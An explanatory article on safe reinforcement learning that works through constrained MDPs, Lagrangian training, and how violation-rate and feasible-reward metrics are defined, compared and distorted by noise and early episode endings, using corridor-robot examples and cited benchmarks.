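# Constraint violation rate and feasible reward in safe reinforcement learning with noisy observations

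## What safe reinforcement learning measures and where noise enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the agent must respect. For example, a car must not hit anything, a motor must not exceed its rated torque, and a drug dose must stay below a maximum. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as earning the highest cumulative reward while satisfying the safety constraints, both during training and in use.

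Studies of safe reinforcement learning often plot two curves during training. The violation rate is the share of episodes in which the agent breaks a limit at least once, and feasible reward is the reward it earns without breaking one. Noisy sensors make both curves harder to interpret. A rise in the violation rate could mean that the agent is behaving worse or that the record is wrong, and the curves may no longer show which of two methods is better.

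### A robot and a wall

Suppose a wheeled robot starts in a straight corridor, 10 metres from a wall it must not touch. The *state* is whatever matters for what happens next, here the robot's distance from the wall. At each time step the robot takes an *action*, rolling up to half a metre forwards or backwards, which leads to a new state. It then receives a *reward* of one point for each metre it moved towards the wall, or minus one for each metre it moved away. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. An *episode* is one run from the starting line, say 40 steps long, and the *return* is the total reward for the episode. A robot that stops half a metre short of the wall has a return of 9.5, while one that keeps rolling until it hits the wall has a return of 10.

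The example simplifies tasks that researchers use. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated robots that earn reward for the distance they cover but are barred from part of the track. Agents trained without this constraint tended to enter the barred area for the extra reward, while agents trained with it learned to stay out, usually with a lower return. The benchmark scores each method by its violation rate and feasible reward.

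### The constrained Markov decision process

States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the earlier history. The constrained version (CMDP) adds a cost $c$, typically 1 at each step in which the agent breaks the limit and 0 otherwise, and a budget $d$:

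$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $r$ is the reward. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes the policy produces. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later steps count for less; the corridor example uses $\gamma = 1$. $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return and $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected cost. A policy is feasible if $J_c(\pi) \le d$.

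A feasible policy may still hit the wall in some episodes. Suppose the budget is 0.1, and the robot can either stop short every time (return 9.5, cost 0) or touch the wall for one step every time (return 10, cost 1). The best it can do with these two behaviours is to touch the wall in one episode out of ten, which gives an average return of 9.55 and an average cost of exactly 0.1. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to randomise in this way. "Feasible" therefore has two uses that are easy to confuse. In a CMDP it describes a policy whose average cost is within budget, whereas in "feasible reward" it describes episodes, or parts of episodes, in which no violation has occurred.

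A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody can know in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The agent learns to break the limit if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing useful if it is too large. With a budget, the designer specifies the desired level of safety and the algorithm sets the penalty.

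### The Lagrangian method

The commonest way to find that penalty is the Lagrangian method, which replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of cost reduces the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$. Training alternates between improving the policy on this reward and updating the weight by $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size. The weight rises while the policy's cost $J_c(\pi)$ is above the limit $d$ and falls while it is below. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test tasks, compares the weight to a collision fine for a self-driving car. The designer fixes an acceptable collision rate and raises the fine until the car meets it.

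In the corridor, touching the wall gains the robot half a point, so it does better to stop short when the multiplier (the penalty per touch) is above 0.5. But a robot that always stops short is under budget, so the multiplier falls. Once it drops below 0.5, the robot goes back to hitting the wall and the multiplier rises. The violation rate can therefore average out to the budget over many rounds without matching it in any single round. Real policies change more gradually, but they oscillate too. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes oscillation as a widely recognised weakness of such training, and adds a quadratic penalty that responds immediately, whereas the multiplier lags. The training method alone can therefore make a violation curve oscillate, even without sensor noise.

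### Average budgets and limits at every step

A budget on average cost does little to control how violations are spread across episodes. A robot that leans on the wall for 20 steps in one episode out of 200 has an average cost of 0.1 per episode and a violation rate of 0.5 per cent. A robot that brushes the wall for one step in every tenth episode has the same average cost, but its violation rate is 10 per cent.

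Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing the constraint. One of them, the joint chance constraint, caps the violation rate, meaning the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. It is hard to optimise directly, but a limit on expected cost also limits the violation rate, because the probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violating steps. If each violating step has a cost of 1, a policy that keeps its undiscounted expected cost below 0.1 has a violation rate of at most 10 per cent, and perhaps much less.

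In some applications even one violation is unacceptable, because a single excessive torque can wreck a robot's joint or an overdose can harm a patient. The constraint is then $k(s_t) \le 0$ at every step $t$, where $k$ measures how far the state lies beyond the limit. Wachi and colleagues point out that such strict requirements usually improve safety but reduce reward.

Setting an average violation budget to zero does not reliably eliminate violations. *AutoCost* (2023) tested this on Safety Gym with two standard algorithms, Constrained Policy Optimization and a Lagrangian version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO-Lagrangian). Neither reached zero violations, even after training converged.

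Engineers more often enforce stepwise limits with a separate safety layer, which corrects an action before the machine carries it out. If the robot is 0.2 metres from the wall and its policy outputs a move of 0.5 metres towards it, the layer shortens the move. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) refines a layer of this type that also weakened actions leading away from the limit, which left robots stuck near it. The refined layer changes only actions that lead towards the limit. It keeps the original's safety guarantee, which assumes a perfect model of the machine and the constraints. The layer also computes its correction from the state, so an error in the measured distance causes an error in the correction.

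### Safety during training and safety of the finished policy

An agent that learns by trial and error will make mistakes during training. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm that at first moves at random, because it does not yet know what to do, and may hit people working nearby. If the arm trains on physical hardware, each violation is a real collision. Violations in a simulator harm nobody, so what matters there is how the policy behaves once it is deployed.

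Suppose two methods each train the corridor robot for 1,000 episodes, and both produce a policy that never touches the wall. During training, the robot hits the wall in 300 episodes with the first method and in 20 with the second. Tests of the final policies would show no difference in safety, but if the training took place in a real corridor, the first method would have caused 280 more damaging episodes.

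Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim for the required safety only once training has converged from those that guarantee it during training too. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the second kind, which tolerates poor returns during learning but requires every policy the agent uses to stay within the cost budget. The agent follows the policy it is learning until the cost so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of the cost to come, reaches the budget, then switches to a cautious policy prepared beforehand. Under the paper's assumptions, this keeps every episode's policy within budget with high probability.

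Agents can also avoid causing damage during training by doing their trial and error in a simulator. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), agents that trained inside a learned simulator entered no unsafe states in the actual environment during training, since they never acted there. An agent that learned directly in that environment spent roughly 50,000 steps on forbidden grass before it reached its best return. The absence of unsafe states during simulator training does not show how the finished policies behave.

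Ray and colleagues propose measuring safety over the whole of training by the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs divided by the number of steps. With episodes of 40 steps, a cost rate of 0.005 means an average of 0.2 violating steps per episode, twice a budget of 0.1. They want the measure to cover everything the agent did during training, because separate test runs alone would miss accidents during exploration. They acknowledge that a run that alternates between safe and very unsafe phases can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

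Even work aimed at physical machines often reports simulated accidents. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a method for making training on real robots safer, but it prevents falls only in simulation and leaves hardware trials to future work. How well such a result predicts the effect of the same training on a real machine depends on how closely the simulator resembles that machine.

### Four places where noise can enter

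Transition noise changes the state the robot actually reaches. If the robot commands a roll of 0.5 metres on a slippery floor, it may roll 0.47 or 0.53 metres. The usual model is $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \omega_t$, where $f$ gives the expected next state and $\omega_t$ is a random disturbance. Wendl and colleagues assume that the disturbance is Gaussian. A Gaussian disturbance has no maximum size, so no safety margin (the distance a policy keeps from the limit) can reduce the probability of contact to zero. A guarantee on a stepwise limit can therefore hold only with high probability.

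Observation noise corrupts the policy's input without changing the true state, so it affects the world only through the action the policy takes. For example, if a robot is 0.3 metres from a wall but its range finder reads 0.5, the policy may choose a movement that would be safe at 0.5 metres. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) write the action as a draw from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, where $\nu(s)$ is the corrupted version of the true state $s$. They name sensor noise and errors in upstream perception software as realistic causes, but they analyse an adversary that picks the most harmful error within a fixed size limit, which is a harsher test than random error of the same size.

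A task is partially observable when the current observation does not determine the state, either because the reading is inaccurate or because something relevant is out of view. Earlier observations then provide useful information, so a policy with a memory or a filter that combines several readings can do better than one that uses only the latest reading.

Whether a violation occurs depends on the actual state, but whether it is recorded depends on the instrument measuring that state. When a simulator checks for violations using the exact state, its record is correct even if the policy receives noisy observations. A physical robot may use the same range finder to steer and to log contacts, so a single faulty reading can both cause a collision and prevent it from being recorded.

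The recorded cost also affects training. A Lagrangian method uses it to set the penalty weight, so false alarms push the robot further from the wall and missed contacts let it come closer. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tested a language-model agent in five small grid worlds, adding false alarms to its danger signal at rates of up to 50 per cent. In two of the worlds, the false alarms had no effect at any of the rates tested. In another, Boat Race, the normalised score dropped from 1.00 to −0.50 at a rate of 5 per cent and recovered at higher rates. The paper suggests that rare false alarms may mislead the agent, while frequent ones lead it to discount them. The result could also be due to chance, since the test used only three rounds of three episodes.

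Other algorithms account for uncertainty in the feedback they have recorded. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) estimates the cost of each state from the feedback on past visits and subtracts an allowance for error. Before it has any feedback, the algorithm treats every action as safe, so it has to enter some unsafe states to learn that they are unsafe.

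Noise can also enter through expert demonstrations. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), nobody can write the limit down, so the agent has to infer it from experts who respect it. If every expert stops by the 9.5-metre mark although more reward lies beyond it, the agent infers that going further is forbidden. If some experts hit the wall, the agent may place the limit too far forward. It can then hit the wall even if its sensors are perfect and it obeys the limit it learned. Liu, Luo and colleagues created such flawed data by inserting random actions into the experts' behaviour until 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations contained a violation.

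Several of these errors can occur together in one robot. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) describes a planner that is designed to avoid obstacles completely but still sometimes violates its limits. The paper attributes this partly to errors in the estimated positions of the robot and the obstacles, and to imperfect tracking of the planned path. The estimation errors are observation noise, while imperfect tracking acts like transition noise because it changes where the robot goes.

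A study of "noise" may therefore concern something other than the agent's observations. For example, the benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues plots violation rate and feasible reward for flawed demonstrations and for random disturbances of the transition. Neither experiment corrupts the policy's observations, so the curves cannot show how a method performs with a faulty range finder.

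## How violation rate and feasible reward are defined

Papers can define violation rate and feasible reward differently. One may count violations per time step and another per episode. They may also differ in how they treat the reward from an episode with a violation, which can reverse the ranking of two methods.

### The first pair of curves

Violation rate and feasible reward go back to work on inverse constrained reinforcement learning. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a cartoon of two bridges, with a lion on the lower one. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there for reward alone learns to take the lower bridge, where the lion would eat it in the real world.

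Each agent was scored in two versions of its environment. The constrained environment represents the real world and ends the episode as soon as the agent violates a constraint. The agent's "true reward" is the reward it has collected by then. The nominal environment is the simulator, where the episode continues after a violation. The average number of violations per time step was measured there.

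The violation rate would be a poor measure in the constrained environment, where each episode ends at its first violation. The per-step rate would mostly reflect how soon that violation came: 50 per cent if the agent fails at step 2, and 1 per cent if it fails at step 100. Letting episodes continue after a violation shows how much time the agent would spend beyond the limit. However, the reward curve covers behaviour only up to the first violation, while the violation curve also includes everything the agent does afterwards.

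Two of the test robots, a two-legged HalfCheetah and a four-legged Ant, earned reward for distance and could move backwards more easily than forwards. They were not allowed to go back beyond −3 on the track. An agent that ignored this limit would soon cross it, and its true reward would be only the small amount it had earned by then.

Using both metrics also revealed the opposite failure, which would not have shown up in the violation rate alone. When Anwar and colleagues transferred the limits learned on the Ant to two other robots, two baseline methods had no violations but earned less true reward than an agent that ignored the limits, apparently because the baselines had forbidden too much.

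### Counting by episode or by step

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues introduced the names "constraint violation rate" and "feasible cumulative rewards", and it switched from steps to episodes. It defines the violation rate as the probability that a policy violates a constraint in a trajectory, meaning the record of one episode. Suppose a test has $N$ episodes, and episode $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps, of which $C_i$ are in violation. The two rates are

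$$V_{\text{episode}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{C_i>0\},\qquad V_{\text{step}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}C_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}T_i},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{C_i>0\}$ is 1 if episode $i$ contains a violation and 0 if it does not.

If all episodes have the same length $T$, each violating episode has between 1 and $T$ violating steps, so

$$V_{\text{step}}\;\le\;V_{\text{episode}}\;\le\;T\,V_{\text{step}} .$$

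This range is wide. HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so a per-step rate of 0.1 per cent could mean a violation in one episode out of 1,000 or in every episode. Converting a 2021-style curve into a benchmark-style curve therefore requires the records of individual episodes.

Counting violations by episode fits one of the training objectives that the benchmark describes, in which the cost of a trajectory is $1-\prod\phi(s,a)$ and $\phi(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that action $a$ is safe in state $s$. One step with $\phi$ near 0 brings the product near 0 and the cost near 1, however safe the other steps are. If every $\phi$ is 0 or 1 and matches the true limit, the expected cost is the per-episode violation rate.

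In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) object that under this objective the whole trajectory counts as unsafe after a single doubtful step, so the agent has no reason to return to safety and may become too cautious. The per-episode rate has the same weakness, since a robot that crosses a boundary and immediately turns back scores no better than one that stays across it. This rate is easiest to justify when a single violation causes the harm, as with an overdose.

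Per-step rates also come in two versions. The formula above, which Jang, Song and Park (2023) use in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, pools the steps of all test episodes. The other version averages the rates of the individual episodes, which can give a different number when their lengths differ. If one episode has 5 violations in 10 steps and another has none in 90, the pooled rate is 5 per cent, but the average of the two episodes' rates is 25 per cent.

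### The cost rate over all of training

The cost rate that Ray and colleagues proposed for Safety Gym has the same form as the pooled per-step rate but covers every episode since training began. After $K$ training episodes it is

$$\rho_K=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}C_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}T_i},$$

where $C_i$ is now the total cost of episode $i$, which equals the number of violating steps if each costs 1. Each episode comes from whatever policy the agent had at the time, so the cost rate describes a training history, and the present policy contributes only its latest part.

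Suppose an agent violates the limit in 4 of its 40 steps in each of the first 500 episodes and never violates it again. Its cost rate is 0.1 after 500 episodes, 0.05 after 1,000 and 0.01 after 5,000. The curve keeps falling although the agent's behaviour stopped changing at episode 500. If the agent returns to its earlier violation rate for 50 episodes after episode 5,000, the cost rate rises only from 0.010 to about 0.011, while the per-step rate of the current policy jumps from 0 to 0.1.

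### Violation measured against a budget

Theoretical work on CMDPs often uses another quantity, the cumulative violation, which adds up the cost in excess of the budget $d$. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) defines two versions. For a single constraint and policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ they amount to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

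In the first sum, safe episodes can cancel out unsafe ones. With a budget of 0.1, an agent that runs 100 episodes at an expected cost of 0.3 and then 200 at zero cost has a cumulative violation of $20-20=0$. The second sum, the positive cumulative violation, is 20 for the same history. The second sum is the better description if each unit of cost is a broken part, because later safe episodes don't repair the parts already broken.

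*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) adds up the signed excess first and sets the total to zero if it is negative, so negative values can still cancel positive ones. In its hardest test, the method had a cumulative violation of about 1,207 and a best reward of 0.021 out of a possible 1. The cumulative violation would keep growing in a longer run at the same level of excess, so comparing it with a rate requires the number of episodes.

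### Two definitions of feasible reward in one benchmark

Liu and colleagues define feasible cumulative rewards in their metrics section as the reward the agent collects "before violating any constraint". The captions of their training curves and detailed results tables instead describe the metric as the reward from trajectories without a violation. Reward earned before a violation therefore counts under the first definition but not under the second.

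Let $r_{i,t}$ be the reward at step $t$ of episode $i$, $R_i$ the episode's return, and $k_i$ the step of its first violation. For an episode without a violation (a clean episode), the inner sum in the first formula runs to the end. The two definitions, and a third that some readers might assume, are

$$F_{\text{before}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t<k_i}r_{i,t},\qquad F_{\text{clean}}=\frac{\sum_{i:\,C_i=0}R_i}{\#\{i:\,C_i=0\}},\qquad F_{\text{zero}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,C_i=0}R_i .$$

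$F_{\text{before}}$ is the reward before violation, $F_{\text{clean}}$ is the mean return of the clean episodes, and $F_{\text{zero}}$ is the mean return over all episodes, with violating episodes counted as zero.

One of the benchmark's results helps show which definition it used. In the Biased Pendulum task, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 100 steps. The reward per step is 0.1 if the cart is at or to the right of the origin, rising to 1 at −0.01 or further left. The cart must not go left of −0.015. The method Generative Adversarial Constraint Learning (GACL) broke this limit in 100 per cent of its test episodes and had a feasible reward of 0.85 (standard deviation 0.02).

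With no clean episodes, $F_{\text{clean}}$ has nothing to average and $F_{\text{zero}}$ is 0, so neither can be 0.85. Ordinary return cannot be 0.85 either, because a cart beyond the limit earns a full point per step, which makes any total that includes a violating step at least 1. The score is consistent with $F_{\text{before}}$ for a cart that rushes left. Each step earns at least 0.1, so a score of 0.85 means the cart takes at most 8.5 steps on average before it crosses the limit.

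The definition in the text is therefore more likely to be the right one, and the captions may just be loosely worded. It also agrees with the true reward of Anwar and colleagues, whose evaluation the benchmark follows, according to its paper. One difference is that a violation does not end the benchmark's games. The pendulum game ends when the pole falls or after 100 steps, so the cart can keep moving after a violation, but its feasible reward no longer changes.

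Later publications do not resolve the ambiguity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the benchmark's environments as test beds for the field and includes a table of their limits, but its section on benchmarks defines neither metric. The public code for a 2024 follow-up by Sheng Xu and Guiliang Liu builds on the benchmark's code. Its instructions, posted by Jasonxu1225 in *Uncertainty-aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to plot results by entering the location of the training logs and running a script, but do not define the metrics. A user can therefore reproduce the curves without learning which version of feasible reward they show.

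### When the definition decides the ranking

Suppose two policies each run for ten episodes. Policy A has five episodes without a violation, each with a return of 100, and five with a violation, each with a return of 200, of which it earns 80 before the violation. Policy B has ten episodes without a violation, each with a return of 85.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
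| Violation rate per episode | 50% | 0% | – |
| Mean return | 150 | 85 | A |
| Reward before violation, $F_{\text{before}}$ | 90 | 85 | A |
| Mean of clean episodes, $F_{\text{clean}}$ | 100 | 85 | A |
| Violating episodes count as zero, $F_{\text{zero}}$ | 50 | 85 | B |

A has the higher feasible reward under either of the benchmark's two definitions, even though it breaks the limit in half its episodes. B has a much higher feasible reward than A if violating episodes count as zero.

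The three scores are linked. If $v$ is the per-episode violation rate and $P$ is the average reward that violating episodes earn before the violation, then

$$F_{\text{zero}}=(1-v)\,F_{\text{clean}},\qquad F_{\text{before}}=F_{\text{zero}}+vP .$$

For policy A, $F_{\text{before}}$ is $50+0.5\times80=90$. A stays ahead of B on this measure only if it earns more than 70 before each violation. If the violations came after 60 points, A would score 80 and fall behind B. $F_{\text{before}}$ therefore depends on when violations occur, which neither the violation rate nor the mean reward of the clean episodes measures.

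The mean reward of the clean episodes is also flawed, because it can rise when a policy gets worse. For example, a task might have five easy starting positions, from which a careful policy earns 100, and five hard ones, from which it earns 60. The careful policy never breaks the limit, so its clean mean is 80. A reckless policy also earns 100 from the easy positions but breaks the limit from all the hard ones. Those episodes are excluded from the average, so its clean mean is 100.

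This measure also becomes unreliable as violations become common. In a test of 50 episodes with a violation rate of 88 per cent, only six episodes are left to average. Early in training there may be none. The researcher must then leave a gap in the curve, enter a zero or drop that training run, and each choice gives a different curve. Dropping runs makes the results look best, because it removes those in which every episode violated the constraint.

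Counting violating episodes as zero avoids the gap, but it penalizes violations only if zero is a bad score. In the benchmark's highway task with a speed limit, GACL had a feasible reward of about −19. A policy that broke the limit at the first step of every episode would score 0 and appear better. The reward before violation has the same problem wherever a typical episode loses points, because fewer losses are counted when the violation comes early. Both measures work as intended only when rewards are mostly positive or the researcher sets a suitably low score for failure.

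A success rate avoids some of these difficulties when a task has a clear goal. Jang and colleagues count an episode as a success if the agent reaches the goal without any violation. This is $F_{\text{zero}}$ with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. They also report how often the agent reaches the goal regardless of violations. Two baselines seemed to do well on that second measure in wall-following and surface-wiping tasks, but most of their completed runs included violations and so did not count as successes.

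### What a violation rate leaves out

Both violation rates count violations without weighting them by severity. In the benchmark's highway task, the speed limit is 40 metres per second, so a car at 40.1 counts the same as a car at 60. The per-episode rate also ignores how long a violation lasts. The per-step rate captures duration but, like average cost, doesn't show how violations are spread across episodes.

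The severity of violations has to be measured separately from their frequency. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the size of violations as well as their frequency, and finds that its method reduces both. However, it defines violation rate unusually, as the percentage of training steps at which the agent *proposes* a forbidden action, which a safety layer then corrects. The rate therefore measures how often the agent needs correcting, and a high value need not mean that anything unsafe happened.

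A combined rate can also hide which limit the agent breaks. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports separate per-step violation rates for a robot's speed, tilt and hip velocity. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm, broke the speed limit in 0.1 per cent of steps, the tilt limit in 43 per cent and the hip limit in 53 per cent. A variant aimed at hip velocity lowered the hip rate to 40 per cent, but its tilt rate was 47 per cent. Another variant, aimed at tilt, cut the tilt rate to 14 per cent and had a hip rate of 45 per cent. An average of the three rates would be of little use if the tilts could topple the robot and the hip movements only caused wear.

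The violation rate also depends on the starting conditions. Liu and colleagues considered highway speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second before choosing 40. Their traffic data came from German motorways, and in many scenarios the car was already going faster than 35 metres per second when the episode began. The violation rate in those scenarios was 100 per cent whatever the policy did, so it could not show any improvement.

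They also tried requiring gaps of 40 and 60 metres between cars instead of 20. Agents that knew the rule learned to keep their distance by often driving off the road. Leaving the road did not break the distance limit, so a low violation rate would not have shown that the agents drove well.

### Episodes that end early

A crash or a fall often ends an episode, and this distorts several of the measures. With the pooled per-step rate, the average cost of an episode is exactly

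$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}C_i \;=\; V_{\text{step}}\times\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}T_i ,$$

the per-step rate times the average number of steps survived. An agent that crashes sooner can therefore have a lower episode cost even though it breaks the limit more often while it is running.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, using a simulated drone that had to stay within a boundary. They altered its sensor readings by up to a set limit and raised that limit in stages. As the limit increased from 0.01 to 0.20, the per-step violation rate rose from 9.2 to 26.4 per cent, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4 to 94 per cent.

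The average episode cost rose from 27 at an alteration size of 0.01 to 55 at 0.05, then fell to 43 at 0.10. Judged by episode cost alone, the drone would seem to cope better with an alteration of 0.10 than with one of 0.05, so Fan and colleagues also report the per-step rate and the share of episodes that ended early.

Their driving task shows how much the definition of a violation matters. Only speeding has a cost. Colliding or driving off the road ends the episode at no cost, which also prevents any further speeding.

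For a test on a physical robot, Fan and colleagues changed the rule. If the robot leaves the track, they count every remaining step as a violation and divide the total number of violations by the full 300 steps. A robot that leaves the track after 93 steps therefore has the other 207 counted as violations, which gives a rate of at least 69 per cent even if it never broke the speed or turning limit. The rule removes the advantage of an early exit, but the rate then mixes actual violations with steps that never took place.

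Early endings also lower the per-episode violation rate, because a short episode offers fewer chances to break the limit. If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of a violation, the probability of at least one violation in $T$ steps is $1-0.99^{T}$, or about 10 per cent over 10 steps, 63 per cent over 100 and more than 99 per cent over 1,000. In the benchmark, pendulum episodes last up to 100 steps and HalfCheetah episodes 1,000, so the same per-episode violation rate in both tasks would mean very different chances of a violation at each step.

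A policy can even have a violation rate of zero because it fails at the task. In the benchmark's Blocked Walker task, a two-legged robot must stay out of the region beyond −3, and the episode ends when the robot loses its balance, so a robot that falls immediately never reaches that region. GACL had no violations in this task and the lowest feasible reward of the four methods, which could mean that the robot fell early or that it moved very cautiously. The average episode length would distinguish the two.

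### Measures in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have not settled on one pair of metrics. *ILCL* (2025), which infers constraints that involve the order of events, still uses the per-episode violation rate, where a single violating step makes the whole episode count as a violation. It also reports the average episode reward, but does not mention excluding or cutting short episodes with violations. Papadopoulos and Vouros use neither of the benchmark's metrics in their main comparison and instead report the mean reward and mean cost per episode.

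| Work | How it measures violations | Reward measure beside it |
|---|---|---|
| *ILCL* | Share of episodes with any violation | Mean return |
| *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* | Share of training steps with a forbidden proposed action; size of violation | Return |
| *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* | Cumulative violation, signed and positive | Regret |
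| *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* | Cumulative violation, set to zero if negative | Regret |
| *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Per-step rate for each limit | Reward in evaluation runs |
| Papadopoulos and Vouros | Mean episode cost | Mean return |
| Fan and colleagues | Mean episode cost, per-step rate, share of early endings | Mean return |

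Regret is the total reward an agent has missed by not following the best feasible policy from the start. None of the reward measures in the table fits the benchmark's definition of feasible reward. Seven papers are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a reader cannot assume that a paper uses the benchmark's definitions. Everyone computes plain return the same way, but it includes whatever the agent gained by breaking the limit, so it means little without the violation measure next to it.

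The change of metrics also makes it difficult to compare a method's results across papers. Papadopoulos and Vouros retested Variational Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (VICRL), which Liu and colleagues introduced with their benchmark. VICRL had a mean episode cost of 5.49 in a task where a robot had to circle within boundaries. If each violating step costs 1, the mean cost limits the violation rate only when it is below 1, so 5.49 could come from brief violations in every episode or long ones in a few.

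## Theory: why higher reward tends to bring more violations

A constraint changes what an agent learns only if breaking it brings extra reward. CMDP theory makes this precise for expected return $J_r$ and expected cost $J_c$. The results apply only partly to violation rate and feasible reward, because $J_r$ and $J_c$ do not determine either metric.

### Tempting policies

Liu, Guo and colleagues call a policy $\pi^*$ optimal if it is feasible ($J_c(\pi^*)\le d$) and no other feasible policy has a higher expected return. They call a policy $\pi$ tempting if it has a higher expected return than the optimal policy ($J_r(\pi)>J_r(\pi^*)$), and a problem tempting if it has at least one such policy.

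Every tempting policy breaks the constraint. A tempting policy earns more than $\pi^*$, and no feasible policy does, so its expected cost must exceed the budget $d$.

In the corridor with a budget of 0.1, the optimal policy has an average return of 9.55. Touching the wall every time raises the return to 10, but its cost of 1 is ten times the budget. Exceeding the budget does not guarantee a higher return, however. A robot that rolls into the wall and then all the way back to the start also exceeds the budget, yet its return is zero.

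The gain from a tempting policy is limited by how far it goes over budget. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, prove this for constrained bandits, which are problems with a single decision per round. In terms of return, their result is

$$J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi^*)\;\le\;\lambda^*\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi)-d\big),$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the optimal penalty weight. In the corridor this weight is 0.5. Touching every time exceeds the budget by 0.9, so it can gain at most 0.45, which is exactly the difference between 10 and 9.55.

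### Why the best policy uses its whole budget

The optimal policy of a tempting problem has an expected cost of exactly $d$. The proof by Liu, Guo and colleagues shows that any unused budget could buy more return. Suppose that $\pi^*$ cost less than $d$, and let $\pi'$ be a tempting policy, which must cost more than $d$. Before each episode, toss a weighted coin and follow $\pi'$ for the whole episode with probability

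$$\alpha=\frac{d-J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi^*)},$$

and $\pi^*$ otherwise. The expected cost of this mixture is $\alpha J_c(\pi')+(1-\alpha)J_c(\pi^*)=d$, so it is feasible. Its expected return is higher than that of $\pi^*$, because $\pi'$ earns more. A feasible policy would then beat the optimal one, which is impossible.

For example, take a budget of 25 and a supposed optimum with a cost of 15 and a return of 100. If a tempting policy has a cost of 65 and a return of 150, then $\alpha=10/50=0.2$. The mixture has a cost of 25 and a return of 110, so the first policy was not optimal.

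The proof relies on the coin toss. An ordinary policy chooses each action from the current state alone, but the mixture has to store the outcome of the toss until the episode ends. The result therefore holds for an enlarged class of policies that have this extra memory. If the corridor robot could only stop short every time or touch the wall every time, the best feasible choice would be to stop short, which would leave the budget of 0.1 unused.

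Liu, Guo and colleagues argue that the enlarged class is often unnecessary. In most environments, the costs of ordinary policies vary without gaps, they say, so some ordinary policy has a cost of exactly $d$. But that policy may not have the highest return, so this argument alone does not replace the proof.

The result also holds only on average over episodes. A single episode under the optimal policy may have zero cost or a cost far above the budget. Suppose that the budget is 25, each violating step has a cost of 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. An episode's cost is then at most 1,000, so the optimal policy, with an average cost of 25, must have at least one violating step in at least 2.5 per cent of episodes, and may have one in every episode.

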